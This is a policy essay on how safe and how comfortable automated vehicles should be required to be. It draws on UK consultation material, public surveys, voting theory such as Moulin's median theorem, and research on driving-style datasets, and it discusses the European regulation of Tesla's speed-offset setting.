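On 17 June 2026, the Department for Transport published ten draft principles and proposed a minimum standard "equivalent to" careful and competent driving. It argued that nobody had defined a higher standard, and that many of the behaviours some respondents associated with one were behaviours others had listed under careful and competent driving. It also wanted to match the new UN rules, which use the same standard.

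The principles require certain behaviour from automated cars, such as obeying traffic law, staying under control, anticipating hazards, adapting to the weather, behaving predictably and interacting safely with emergency services. The department considered and rejected numerical targets, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. It said that early British fleets would be too small to give statistically significant results, that local collision records were not reliable enough for a benchmark, and that nobody could know a car's crash rate when deciding whether to authorise it.

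Those are good reasons not to make a crash rate the entry test. But the draft relies on the assumption that cars which behave like careful and competent drivers will, as a fleet, be as safe as those drivers. A car could handle every hazard in its tests correctly and still have a rare sensor fault that kills people. Examiners watching it drive would probably never see that fault, so the annual monitoring that the Act requires would have to detect it.

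The consultation closed on 9 September 2026. In its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026), ITS UK, a trade body for transport technology, supports the draft but asks for clear definitions, objective metrics and practical evidence requirements. Many members of the public at the workshops had also asked for something more measurable.

MPs debated the regulation of driverless vehicles on 25 November. The transport minister, Justin Madders, confirmed that the government would keep monitoring the vehicles once they were on the road (Salisbury, 2026, *IMI calls for mandatory competence in automated vehicle safety rules*). The Institute of the Motor Industry objected that the draft sets no competence requirements for the people who repair and recalibrate them. By early December, the government had not published its response to the consultation, so "equivalent" was still a proposal.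 Parliament must approve the final principles, and the government expects the wider framework to be in place in the second half of 2027.

### How the wording of a survey changes the answer

Suraci's *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles* describes two surveys by DG Cities. The first, in December 2024, asked a representative sample of 1,000 people in the UK whether they would use an automated vehicle at different levels of safety.

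| Safety compared with a competent and careful human driver | Willing to use it |
|---|---|
| Slightly less safe | 3.7% |
| As safe | 36.8% |
| Slightly safer | 56.5% |
| Much safer | About 75% |

The largest jump, 33 percentage points, comes when the car becomes as safe as the human driver. That looks more like a natural cutoff than anything in the comfort ratings, though the steps between the labels may not be equal. Even so, most people would not use a car that only just met the proposed British standard.

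Someone who is unwilling to use an automated car, perhaps because they prefer to drive or dislike sharing a taxi's data, might still think it should be allowed. The second survey, in February 2025, measured support for widespread introduction. Support was almost twice as high if automated vehicles would cut deaths and serious injuries by 10% than if they would make no difference. Electronic Specifier reports that a 5% reduction raised support from under half to nearly three-quarters.

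A 5% reduction in national casualties can require a very safe car. If a tenth of traffic were automated and casualties were spread evenly across traffic, those cars would have to halve their casualties to achieve it. People who want a "much safer" car for themselves but need only a 5% improvement for the country may therefore be asking for similar levels of safety in both cases.

In the December survey, 92% of respondents also underestimated how many people were killed or seriously injured on British roads in 2023. The average guess was 11,402, and the official figure was 29,711. Someone who believed the average guess would therefore think a 10% reduction meant about 1,140 fewer people killed or seriously injured, when it would actually mean about 2,970 fewer.

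Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, gave 499 people in China scenarios with different frequencies of traffic deaths, some for self-driving cars and some for human-driven ones, and asked whether the risk was acceptable. They did not ask people to compare the two kinds of car directly. For each kind, they fitted a curve relating the share who accepted the risk to the logarithm of its frequency, then compared the frequencies at which acceptance was equal. For example, if half of respondents accept four deaths per 100,000 people from human driving but only one from self-driving cars, self-driving cars have to be four times as safe.

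Their answer was four to five times as safe, which means 75% to 80% fewer deaths. They called this the criterion for tolerable risk. For a risk to be broadly acceptable, half of respondents wanted it to be about 100 times lower than the current risk from traffic. The survey therefore supports two thresholds that differ by a factor of 20 or more, depending on whether "acceptable" means that people will put up with the risk or that they hardly worry about it.

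The stricter threshold would be almost impossible to verify. Showing that a vehicle meets a limit four times as strict as the European figure would take about 120 million hours of driving without a death, and a limit 100 times as strict would take three billion.

Some cars may already meet the looser standard. The Department for Transport cites Waymo research that found the company's robotaxis had 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers in the United States, which makes them 6.7 times as safe by that measure. The result concerns injuries rather than deaths and comes from one company on American roads. If it holds elsewhere, the dispute over the required level of safety matters most for companies whose cars are less safe than Waymo's.

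Surveys about trust in automation can produce more pessimistic results because they don't measure how safe people think a car needs to be. Awan (2026) reports a May 2026 survey for the carmaker Xpeng in six European countries, in which British drivers were the most sceptical of full autonomy. People may be reluctant to give up control of a car however safe they believe it to be.

### Why people demand more of machines

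In *How safe is safe enough?*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) report three studies with 4,566 participants in total and attribute much of the demand for extreme safety to two biases. Algorithm aversion is a reluctance to rely on a program even when it performs better than a person. The better-than-average effect is people's tendency to overrate their own skill. For every 100 crashes an average driver has, a car that is 20% safer would have 80, but a driver who expects to have only 50 will see that car as a step down.

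They found both biases hard to overcome and suggested that advocates of automated cars may be wrong to emphasise safety. Suraci concludes nearly the opposite, that safety gains are an effective way to win support. Both could be right, because promising fewer road casualties may persuade people to allow automated cars without persuading confident drivers to ride in them.

Most drivers can be safer than average without overrating themselves, so the demand for more safety is not necessarily just a bias that a regulator would have some reason to discount. In the earlier example of drunk, distracted and reckless drivers, the other four-fifths of driving had half the average death rate. Moving that driving to cars of average safety would double its risk.

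Other reasons for strictness don't depend on misjudging anything. Some respondents to the call for evidence pointed out that automated vehicles may vary less than human drivers and so be consistently wrong in certain situations. A software fault can affect everyone who encounters the fleet, which is many more people than one driver's bad habit affects. Passengers also cannot reduce the risk by paying more attention, as drivers can.

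People can be lenient towards machines too. One non-driver in Leicester argued that since society does not ban all human drivers after one accident, automated cars deserve the same chance.

### Total harm or harm to each group

People who want the same improvement in safety can still disagree about whether a car may protect its passengers at the expense of cyclists. Koopman and Widen (2023), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, argue that lowering total risk is not enough, because a fleet could reduce deaths overall while moving risk onto vulnerable people or driving in a way that would count as negligent in a human. On their view, a company can't excuse its car for running a red light and hitting someone by pointing to lives saved elsewhere.

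According to the Department for Transport, many respondents to the call for evidence similarly wanted automated vehicles to make every group of road users safer, and several wanted incident data for each type of road user. Others worried that the cars' sensors might fail to recognise wheelchair users, people with guide dogs, small children or people with darker skin. A minority thought fairness had nothing to do with road safety or that the UN rules already covered it.

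The argument for using total deaths is that a rule against making any group less safe could block a car that saves many lives. If a fleet prevented 50 deaths among drivers and pedestrians but caused one extra death among motorcyclists, the rule would keep it off the road, and most of those 50 people would presumably have objected.

A strict rule would also fail good cars by chance. Suppose human drivers would injure ten people in each of six groups, and an automated fleet is 20% safer for every group, so it injures eight on average. Random variation gives each group about an 18% chance of recording more than ten injuries, and there is about a 70% chance that at least one of the six appears worse off. A rule that protects each group therefore needs a tolerance or far more data.

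The consultation seems unclear about how strict the draft principles should be. It says that better road safety overall should not come at the expense of any group, but principle 6 says only that cars should avoid a "disproportionate" increase in risk to any group, and it doesn't define the word. If cyclist deaths rose by 2% while all other deaths halved, the fleet would fail the test in the consultation's explanation but might well pass principle 6. This problem doesn't arise in the Waymo research because injury crashes fell for every group it lists, by 92% for pedestrians and 82% for both cyclists and motorcyclists.

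Most respondents who discussed incident reporting wanted companies to report near misses, because these can reveal a danger before anyone is hurt, but several industry respondents said that near-miss measures were neither useful nor practical for judging automated driving. Another respondent pointed out that comparable data for human drivers usually doesn't exist.

### What people mean by "safe" and "risk"

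Suppose an automated car overtakes a cyclist at 40 mph with 30 centimetres to spare and nobody is hurt. The overtake was safe if judged by casualty figures but dangerously close if judged by the Highway Code. The cyclist was probably frightened, while the passenger may not have noticed. The cyclist, the passenger and people using either measure could all accept "as safe as a careful and competent driver" as the standard and still disagree about whether the car met it.

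The workshop participants mostly defined careful driving by the driver's behaviour, such as anticipating hazards, leaving space and staying calm. They agreed that arriving without incident was not enough if the driver had broken rules on the way. Some rural drivers wanted to replace "careful" with "safe" because they thought it was more measurable. But safety can be measured only after someone decides whether to count casualties, broken rules or frightened cyclists.

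"Safe" can also mean safe from other people. One respondent to the call for evidence described an American case in which two men stopped an automated vehicle and harassed the woman travelling alone in it. By stopping, the car may have done what a careful driver would do when someone stands in the road. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) lists passenger safety and safeguarding separately from road danger among its criteria for allowing these services. The draft national principles leave passenger wellbeing to other parts of the regulatory system.

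The meaning of "risk" also varies. Planners often calculate it as probability times harm, but the workshop participants rarely used statistics to describe safety, and most respondents to the DG Cities survey did not know how many casualties there were. When a survey respondent accepts a "slightly higher risk", it is unclear whether they mean more frequent crashes, worse ones or a less comfortable ride.

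In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), Koopman and Widen argue that industry definitions of safety are too narrow for cars with no human driver. Those definitions concentrate on reducing the risk from hazards that engineers have identified. Koopman and Widen want them to include legal and ethical constraints as well. A company then could not call a car safe that met its average risk target by regularly endangering one group, but disputes about fairness would become part of deciding whether a car is safe.

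The UN rules require freedom from "unreasonable risk", while the British Act refers to vehicles that are "acceptably safe" and to an "acceptably low risk". Some respondents warned that these standards could conflict. A risk might be reasonable because removing it would cost too much, yet still be higher than the public accepts. An approval authority would then have to decide which standard the car must meet.

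## Choosing one limit for people who disagree

People who agree on what "considerate" means can still want different limits, and a planner needs one number. Suppose a regulator asks five people where to cap imposed braking, and they answer 1.5, 2, 2, 3 and 4 m/s². The table shows the limit that each of four rules produces, first with honest answers and then with the last person answering 9 instead of 4.

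| Rule | Honest answers (m/s²) | Last person answers 9 (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Median | 2 | 2 |
| Strictest view | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| At least 80% content | 2 | 2 |

The 80% rule treats each answer as the hardest braking that person would accept. The regulator could instead use the answers only as evidence for its own decision, or let each car's user choose a setting within common bounds.

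### The case for each answer

The average takes account of how far apart people's preferred limits are. If dissatisfaction grows with the square of the distance between the chosen limit and the one a person wanted, the average gives the lowest total (4.0, against 5.25 for the median). The median gives a lower total than the average (3.5 against 4.0) if dissatisfaction grows in proportion to the distance. Choosing between the average and the median depends partly on whether one large disappointment is worse than several small ones that add up to the same distance.

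If the limit is the average of everyone's answers, people can move it closer to what they want by exaggerating. The person who wants 4 can get exactly 4 by answering 11.5. Others can respond by answering zero, and soon the answers no longer show what anyone wants.

The median avoids this and would also beat any other limit in a majority vote. Three of the five people prefer 2 to anything higher, and four prefer it to anything lower. But the median doesn't account for how much the minority would lose. If the strictest person had a neck injury and wanted 0.5 instead of 1.5, the median would still be 2.

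When a limit protects people from injury, the best argument for adopting the strictest person's answer is that the majority's convenience is a poor reason to expose someone to harm. However, the strictest answer usually gets stricter as the group grows, and a single answer of zero would stop automated cars from ever merging ahead of faster traffic.

Requiring a certain share of people to be content is a compromise, and the regulator must then state openly how many people the limit will leave dissatisfied. As with the rating curve for comfort, someone still has to choose the share.

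An accountable authority can consider information that individual survey answers don't contain, such as crash data and queues on slip roads. It has to give reasons, and courts or voters can overrule it. But it may listen to manufacturers more than to cyclists, and the survey evidence it relies on can change with the wording of the question.

A personal setting avoids forcing the same ride on people who want different ones. This is a strong argument for personal settings as long as they affect only the people in the car.

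### Moulin's theorem

Exaggerating doesn't help anyone when the limit is the median, because a false answer can only leave the median unchanged or move it further from what that person wants. The person who wants 4 is already above the median of 2, so answering 9 changes nothing. The person who wants 1.5 can change the result only by answering above 2, which would raise it.

This depends on people having single-peaked preferences. *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* (Jennings, Laraki and colleagues, 2021) defines these as preferences in which a person has one favourite value and always prefers the nearer of two values on the same side of it. Preferences about imposed braking are probably often single-peaked, because a lax limit makes the car merge aggressively and a strict one makes it wait. An exception would be someone who likes both a car that always waits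 and one that merges decisively, but hates anything in between.

Without some such restriction, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies. If people can rank three or more options in any order, every voting rule that can select any of the options either always picks the same person's first choice or sometimes lets someone get a result they prefer by answering falsely.

In *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, Moulin (1980) assumed that preferences are single-peaked and that each person reports only a favourite limit. Suppose a rule treats everyone alike, never rewards a false answer and never picks a limit when another would be better for someone and worse for nobody. Moulin proved that any such rule takes the median of the reported favourites and some fixed ballots, with fewer fixed ballots than voters. Later writers call the fixed ballots "phantom" votes.

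With five voters, the regulator can add four fixed ballots. Their positions determine the rule.

| Fixed ballots | Resulting limit (m/s²) | Equivalent rule |
|---|---|---|
| Two at zero, two at the top of the scale | 2 | Ordinary median |
| Four at zero | 1.5 | Strictest view |
| Three at zero, one at the top | 2 | At least 80% content |
| Four at the current limit, say 3 | 3 | No change unless everyone wants to move the same way |

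The theorem therefore rules out the average but leaves the regulator a wide choice of rules. Jennings and colleagues single out the rule with evenly spaced fixed ballots, which is the only one of this kind that is also proportional. On a scale from 0 to 5, the ballots are at 1, 2, 3 and 4. If two people want 0 and three want 5, the limit is 3, the same as the average. However, whoever draws up the scale can change the limit. The five original answers give 2 on this scale, but they give 3 on a scale from 0 to 10, where the fixed ballots move to 2, 4, 6 and 8.

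The theorem also doesn't help the regulator choose the voters. If it asks five more people and they all want 4, the median rises from 2 to 4 even though everyone answers honestly.

### Choosing several limits together

A planner needs limits on several quantities, and the median offers less protection against dishonest voting when people vote on each one separately. Moulin noted that even the idea of a single peak does not carry over directly to two dimensions. Barberà, Massó and Serizawa (1998), in *Strategy-Proof voting on Compact Ranges*, show when separate votes still give people no reason to misreport their preferences.

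One condition is that moving any limit towards a person's favourite must please that person, whatever the other limits are. A passenger might accept 3 m/s² of imposed braking in exchange for a quick merge, but prefer 1 m/s² if the merge will be slow anyway. If that passenger expects the others to vote for a slow merge, answering 1 m/s² may serve them better than honestly answering 3 m/s².

The other condition is that the chosen limits must be achievable together. Suppose an automated car joins the motorway 12 m/s slower than the car behind. If it accelerates at a and the other driver brakes at b, the two match speeds after t seconds, where

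(a + b) × t = 12.

Three people each propose a set of limits that just makes this possible.

| Person | Acceleration (m/s²) | Imposed braking (m/s²) | Time to match speeds (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Ben | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Cara | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Median | 1 | 1 | 4 |

Two of the three people support each limit in the bottom row, but together those limits remove only (1 + 1) × 4 = 8 m/s of the difference. A planner that treated them as hard constraints could never go in ahead of such a car, an outcome that none of the three people voted for.

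Barberà and colleagues calculate how much agreement prevents this when the strictness of all the limits cannot exceed a fixed total. If each limit tightens only as far as at least Q of n people want, then m limits are always jointly feasible exactly when

mQ > (m − 1)n.

With 100 people, the rule requires 51 to agree when there are two limits, 67 when there are three and 91 when there are ten. With three limits and three people, it requires unanimity. In the merging example, unanimity would loosen the limits to 2 m/s², 2 m/s² and 6 seconds, which is laxer than any of the three proposals.

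Another of their solutions is more practical. Engineers first find a range for each limit so that every combination of values works. People then vote within those ranges and can leave them only by unanimous agreement. For the merge, the strictest values allowed could be 1.5 m/s², 1.5 m/s² and 4 seconds, or 1 m/s², 2 m/s² and 4 seconds. Both sets remove exactly 12 m/s, but the second set puts more of the burden on the driver behind. The engineers who choose the ranges therefore make part of the decision before anyone votes.

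### Who bears the effect

These rules count everyone's answer equally, but the limit may affect the five people differently. A passenger can accept a rougher ride for themselves, but not hard braking on behalf of the driver behind or a higher risk of injury on behalf of a pedestrian. This suggests making comfort a personal setting and imposing common limits on braking and risk.

One reply is that the same person is sometimes the passenger in a merging automated car and sometimes the driver behind it, so people might agree to a laxer limit in return for quicker merges. That is reasonable for people who spend similar amounts of time in both roles, but it doesn't work for a cyclist who never rides in an automated car, because they take on the risk and get little of the benefit.

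When strangers share a robotaxi, one passenger's comfort setting affects the others. A passenger in a hurry cannot consent to a rough ride for one who gets carsick. Using the strictest passenger's setting seems fair here because the group is small and anyone who finds the ride too slow can book a private one next time. A sleeping passenger or a small child cannot state a preference, so the operator needs a default that suits them.

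A gentle ride can also slow the traffic behind. Accelerating from a traffic light to 14 m/s at 1 m/s² instead of 2 m/s² delays the car by about 3.5 seconds, and if 20 drivers are behind it, they may lose 70 seconds between them. Drivers already put up with this from cautious humans, so a common limit on delay can be generous, but one is still needed to rule out very slow acceleration. A passenger who likes late, firm braking also makes the driver behind brake firmly. Even a setting that seems to affect only the passenger's comfort can therefore need limits at both ends.

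### Personal settings in research

*StyleDrive* (Hao, Jing and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset of nearly 30,000 driving scenes labelled aggressive, normal or conservative, and a benchmark that scores planners differently for each style. The benchmark relaxes the thresholds for comfortable acceleration and jerk by 20% for the aggressive style and tightens them by 20% for the conservative one. An acceleration threshold of 2 m/s², for example, would become 2.4 or 1.6 m/s².

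The benchmark also varies the shortest acceptable time to collision by driving style, from 0.8 seconds for aggressive to 1.0 for normal and 1.2 for conservative. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, the aggressive limit allows a gap of 8 metres and the conservative limit requires 12. So the style setting affects the margin left for other people as well as the passenger's comfort. In one of the dataset's merging scenes, the aggressive driver on the main road ignores a car trying to join, while the conservative driver brakes to let it in.

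One planner lost 2.62 of 100 points on the score for avoiding at-fault collisions when the researchers made it drive aggressively in every scene, and 1.77 when they made it drive conservatively. The benchmark cannot measure how hard an aggressive style makes other vehicles brake, because those vehicles don't react.

*PersonaDrive* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) separates urgency from comfort and combines three levels of each into nine kinds of rider. A parent rushing a burned child to hospital can therefore ask for a ride that is both fast and smooth. The dataset checks require a time to collision of at least 1.0 second for every kind of rider, which is closer to a common bound. The bound isn't firm, because the researchers keep the best-scoring attempt if a scene repeatedly fails the checks.

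A common bound also needs more than a fixed weight on safety. Mo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving*, simulated a car that learns how much each passenger cares about speed, smoothness and motion sickness. Collision risk always gets half the total weight, and a separate safety supervisor checks the next 1.5 seconds and can override the planner. They tested three invented passengers, each at low, medium and high susceptibility to motion sickness. Alice cares only about speed, Bob trades speed against discomfort, and Zoey enjoys speed until she reaches a specific level of sickness.

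There were no collisions in 2,304 learning drives or 1,188 test drives. The supervisor overrode 1.621% of control steps during learning, or about one every 15 seconds. In the final tests, the override rate was lowest for Bob with high susceptibility (0.625%) and highest for Alice with high susceptibility (4.271%). The passenger's taste also seems to have affected how close the car came to others. The average shortest time to collision was between 1.6 and 3.5 seconds for Alice and between 3.8 and 4.5 seconds for Bob. Each average covers only four drives, but the ranges do not overlap, even though the weight on collision risk was the same for both passengers.

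Zoey's results show why some personal preferences need a hard constraint. The passengers' average satisfaction improved in seven of the nine cases, but it fell sharply for Zoey with high susceptibility. One of four test drives exceeded her sickness threshold for 7.75 seconds. The learned weights penalized crossing the threshold but did not prohibit it.

The car also exceeded its normal motion limits during emergency behaviour, when the planner found no solution or the supervisor stepped in. This happened on 106 control steps across learning and testing. The worst sideways acceleration was 11.7 m/s², against a limit of 2.2 m/s². Any common limit therefore has to cover emergency behaviour as well as the normal planner. No real passengers took part, so the study tests the method but doesn't show what people want.

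### Selectable driving styles on the road

Tesla already sells cars with selectable driving styles in Full Self-Driving, its supervised driver-assistance system, and in October 2025 it added one called "Mad Max". According to the release note quoted in SlashGear's *Tesla's 'Mad Max Mode' Has The Government's Attention*, the style has "higher speeds and more frequent lane changes" than the existing "Hurry" style. Carrier Management (2025) reports that the American regulator NHTSA asked Tesla for information and said that the driver is "fully responsible" for obeying traffic law. A pedestrian can still be injured, even though the driver is responsible for any violation.

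A style name is also harder to check than a number. In August 2026, Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, said the company would not bring back a setting that let owners choose their maximum speed, and called it an "anti-pattern" (快科技's *车主诉求被拒！特斯拉砍掉FSD最高速度设置* (2026)).

European regulators have concentrated on a setting that does have a numerical limit. It let drivers allow the car to exceed the speed limit by up to 50%, or to travel at 45 km/h in a 30 km/h zone. A car has 2.25 times as much kinetic energy at 45 km/h as at 30 km/h. *Tesla Full Self-Driving repeatedly exceeded speed limits, attempted prohibited cyclist passes* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reports that a Belgian road-safety group found the system speeding in most of the 30 km/h zones it tested around Brussels.

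Governments and safety groups wanted different limits on this setting. Sweden urged the EU not to approve the system unless it stopped letting cars exceed posted limits (InsideEVs, *Tesla FSD Finally Reached Europe. Now Speed Limits May Slow Its Expansion*). The European Transport Safety Council argued that the setting breaks UN and EU rules (ETSC, *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules*, 2026). Germany's transport ministry accepted speeds up to 10% over the limit, arguing that small excesses can sometimes smooth traffic flow (Nedelea, *Tesla FSD Just Got The Green Light From Germany*).

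On 3 November 2026, the Dutch vehicle authority RDW approved Tesla's request to cut the maximum speed margin from 50% to 10% (Afonso, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*, 2026). The setting will also return to zero each time the car starts, and other speed functions will be off by default. RDW notified the nine other EU countries that rely on its approval, according to IT之家's *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整* (2026). EU countries may vote on wider approval on 15 December (ETSC, *Q&A*, 2026).

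Each driver can then choose a setting up to a common maximum. At 10% over the speed limit, the car has 21% more kinetic energy than at the limit, compared with 125% more at 50% over. The driver is still choosing that extra risk for people outside the car. The ministry's reason is stronger on a motorway, where traffic behind may benefit, than in a 30 km/h zone with children crossing.

### Revising a limit

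Better evidence may later show that a limit is wrong, whatever rule produced it. A regulator can prepare for this by publishing a short record with the limit. The table gives an invented example for a limit of 3 m/s² on imposed braking.

| Part of the record | Example |
|---|---|
| Reason | Four in five following drivers accept this much braking, and a stricter limit would double queues on short slip roads |
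| Review date | Two years after approval, or sooner if rear-end collisions after merges rise by a fifth |
| Monitoring data | Imposed braking in every merge, waiting times, collisions and complaints |
| People consulted | How many passengers, other drivers, cyclists and pedestrians took part, what each group wanted and who did not respond |

Publishing the reason for a limit lets the review test it. For example, the German ministry would allow cars to exceed the speed limit by 10% to improve traffic flow, and this argument fails if traffic flows no better. The record of who took part matters because gaps are easy to forget. The British government recorded that no disability groups responded to its 2025 call for evidence, so a later review can seek them out.

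Some monitoring data arrive quickly. A regulator needs about 3,100 independent merges to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 6% in the share of merges that exceed the limit, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. A fleet of 1,500 cars that each merge 20 times an hour would complete that many in about six minutes. A change in the death rate could take years to detect, so an early review has to rely mostly on braking, near misses and injuries.

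The main objection to revising the limit is that small changes can add up. Ten annual increases of 5%, each hardly noticeable to the driver behind, would raise a limit of 3 m/s² to 4.9 m/s². People may also get used to harder braking and rate it more leniently, so each survey would seem to justify the next increase. Manufacturers can also afford to attend every review, while most cyclists cannot.

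However, the way a car drives under a fixed limit can change without anyone having to defend the change. As in the earlier Gaussian example, better predictions can make a car more assertive under the same limit and risk level. Traffic and road layouts also change, which can alter the limit's effects.

The regulator can also make drift harder. It can compare each proposal with the original limit instead of the latest one, demand stronger evidence for loosening than for tightening, and restore the original limit automatically if a review doesn't happen on time. Moulin's fixed ballots are a stricter safeguard. With four of them at the current limit, the five voters can change it only if they all want to move it in the same direction. But one voter could then also block a tightening that the other four want.

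The European speed setting shows that a revision can make a limit stricter. Whether the 10% setting also counts as drift depends on the starting point, since it is much lower than Tesla's 50% but higher than the zero Sweden wanted.
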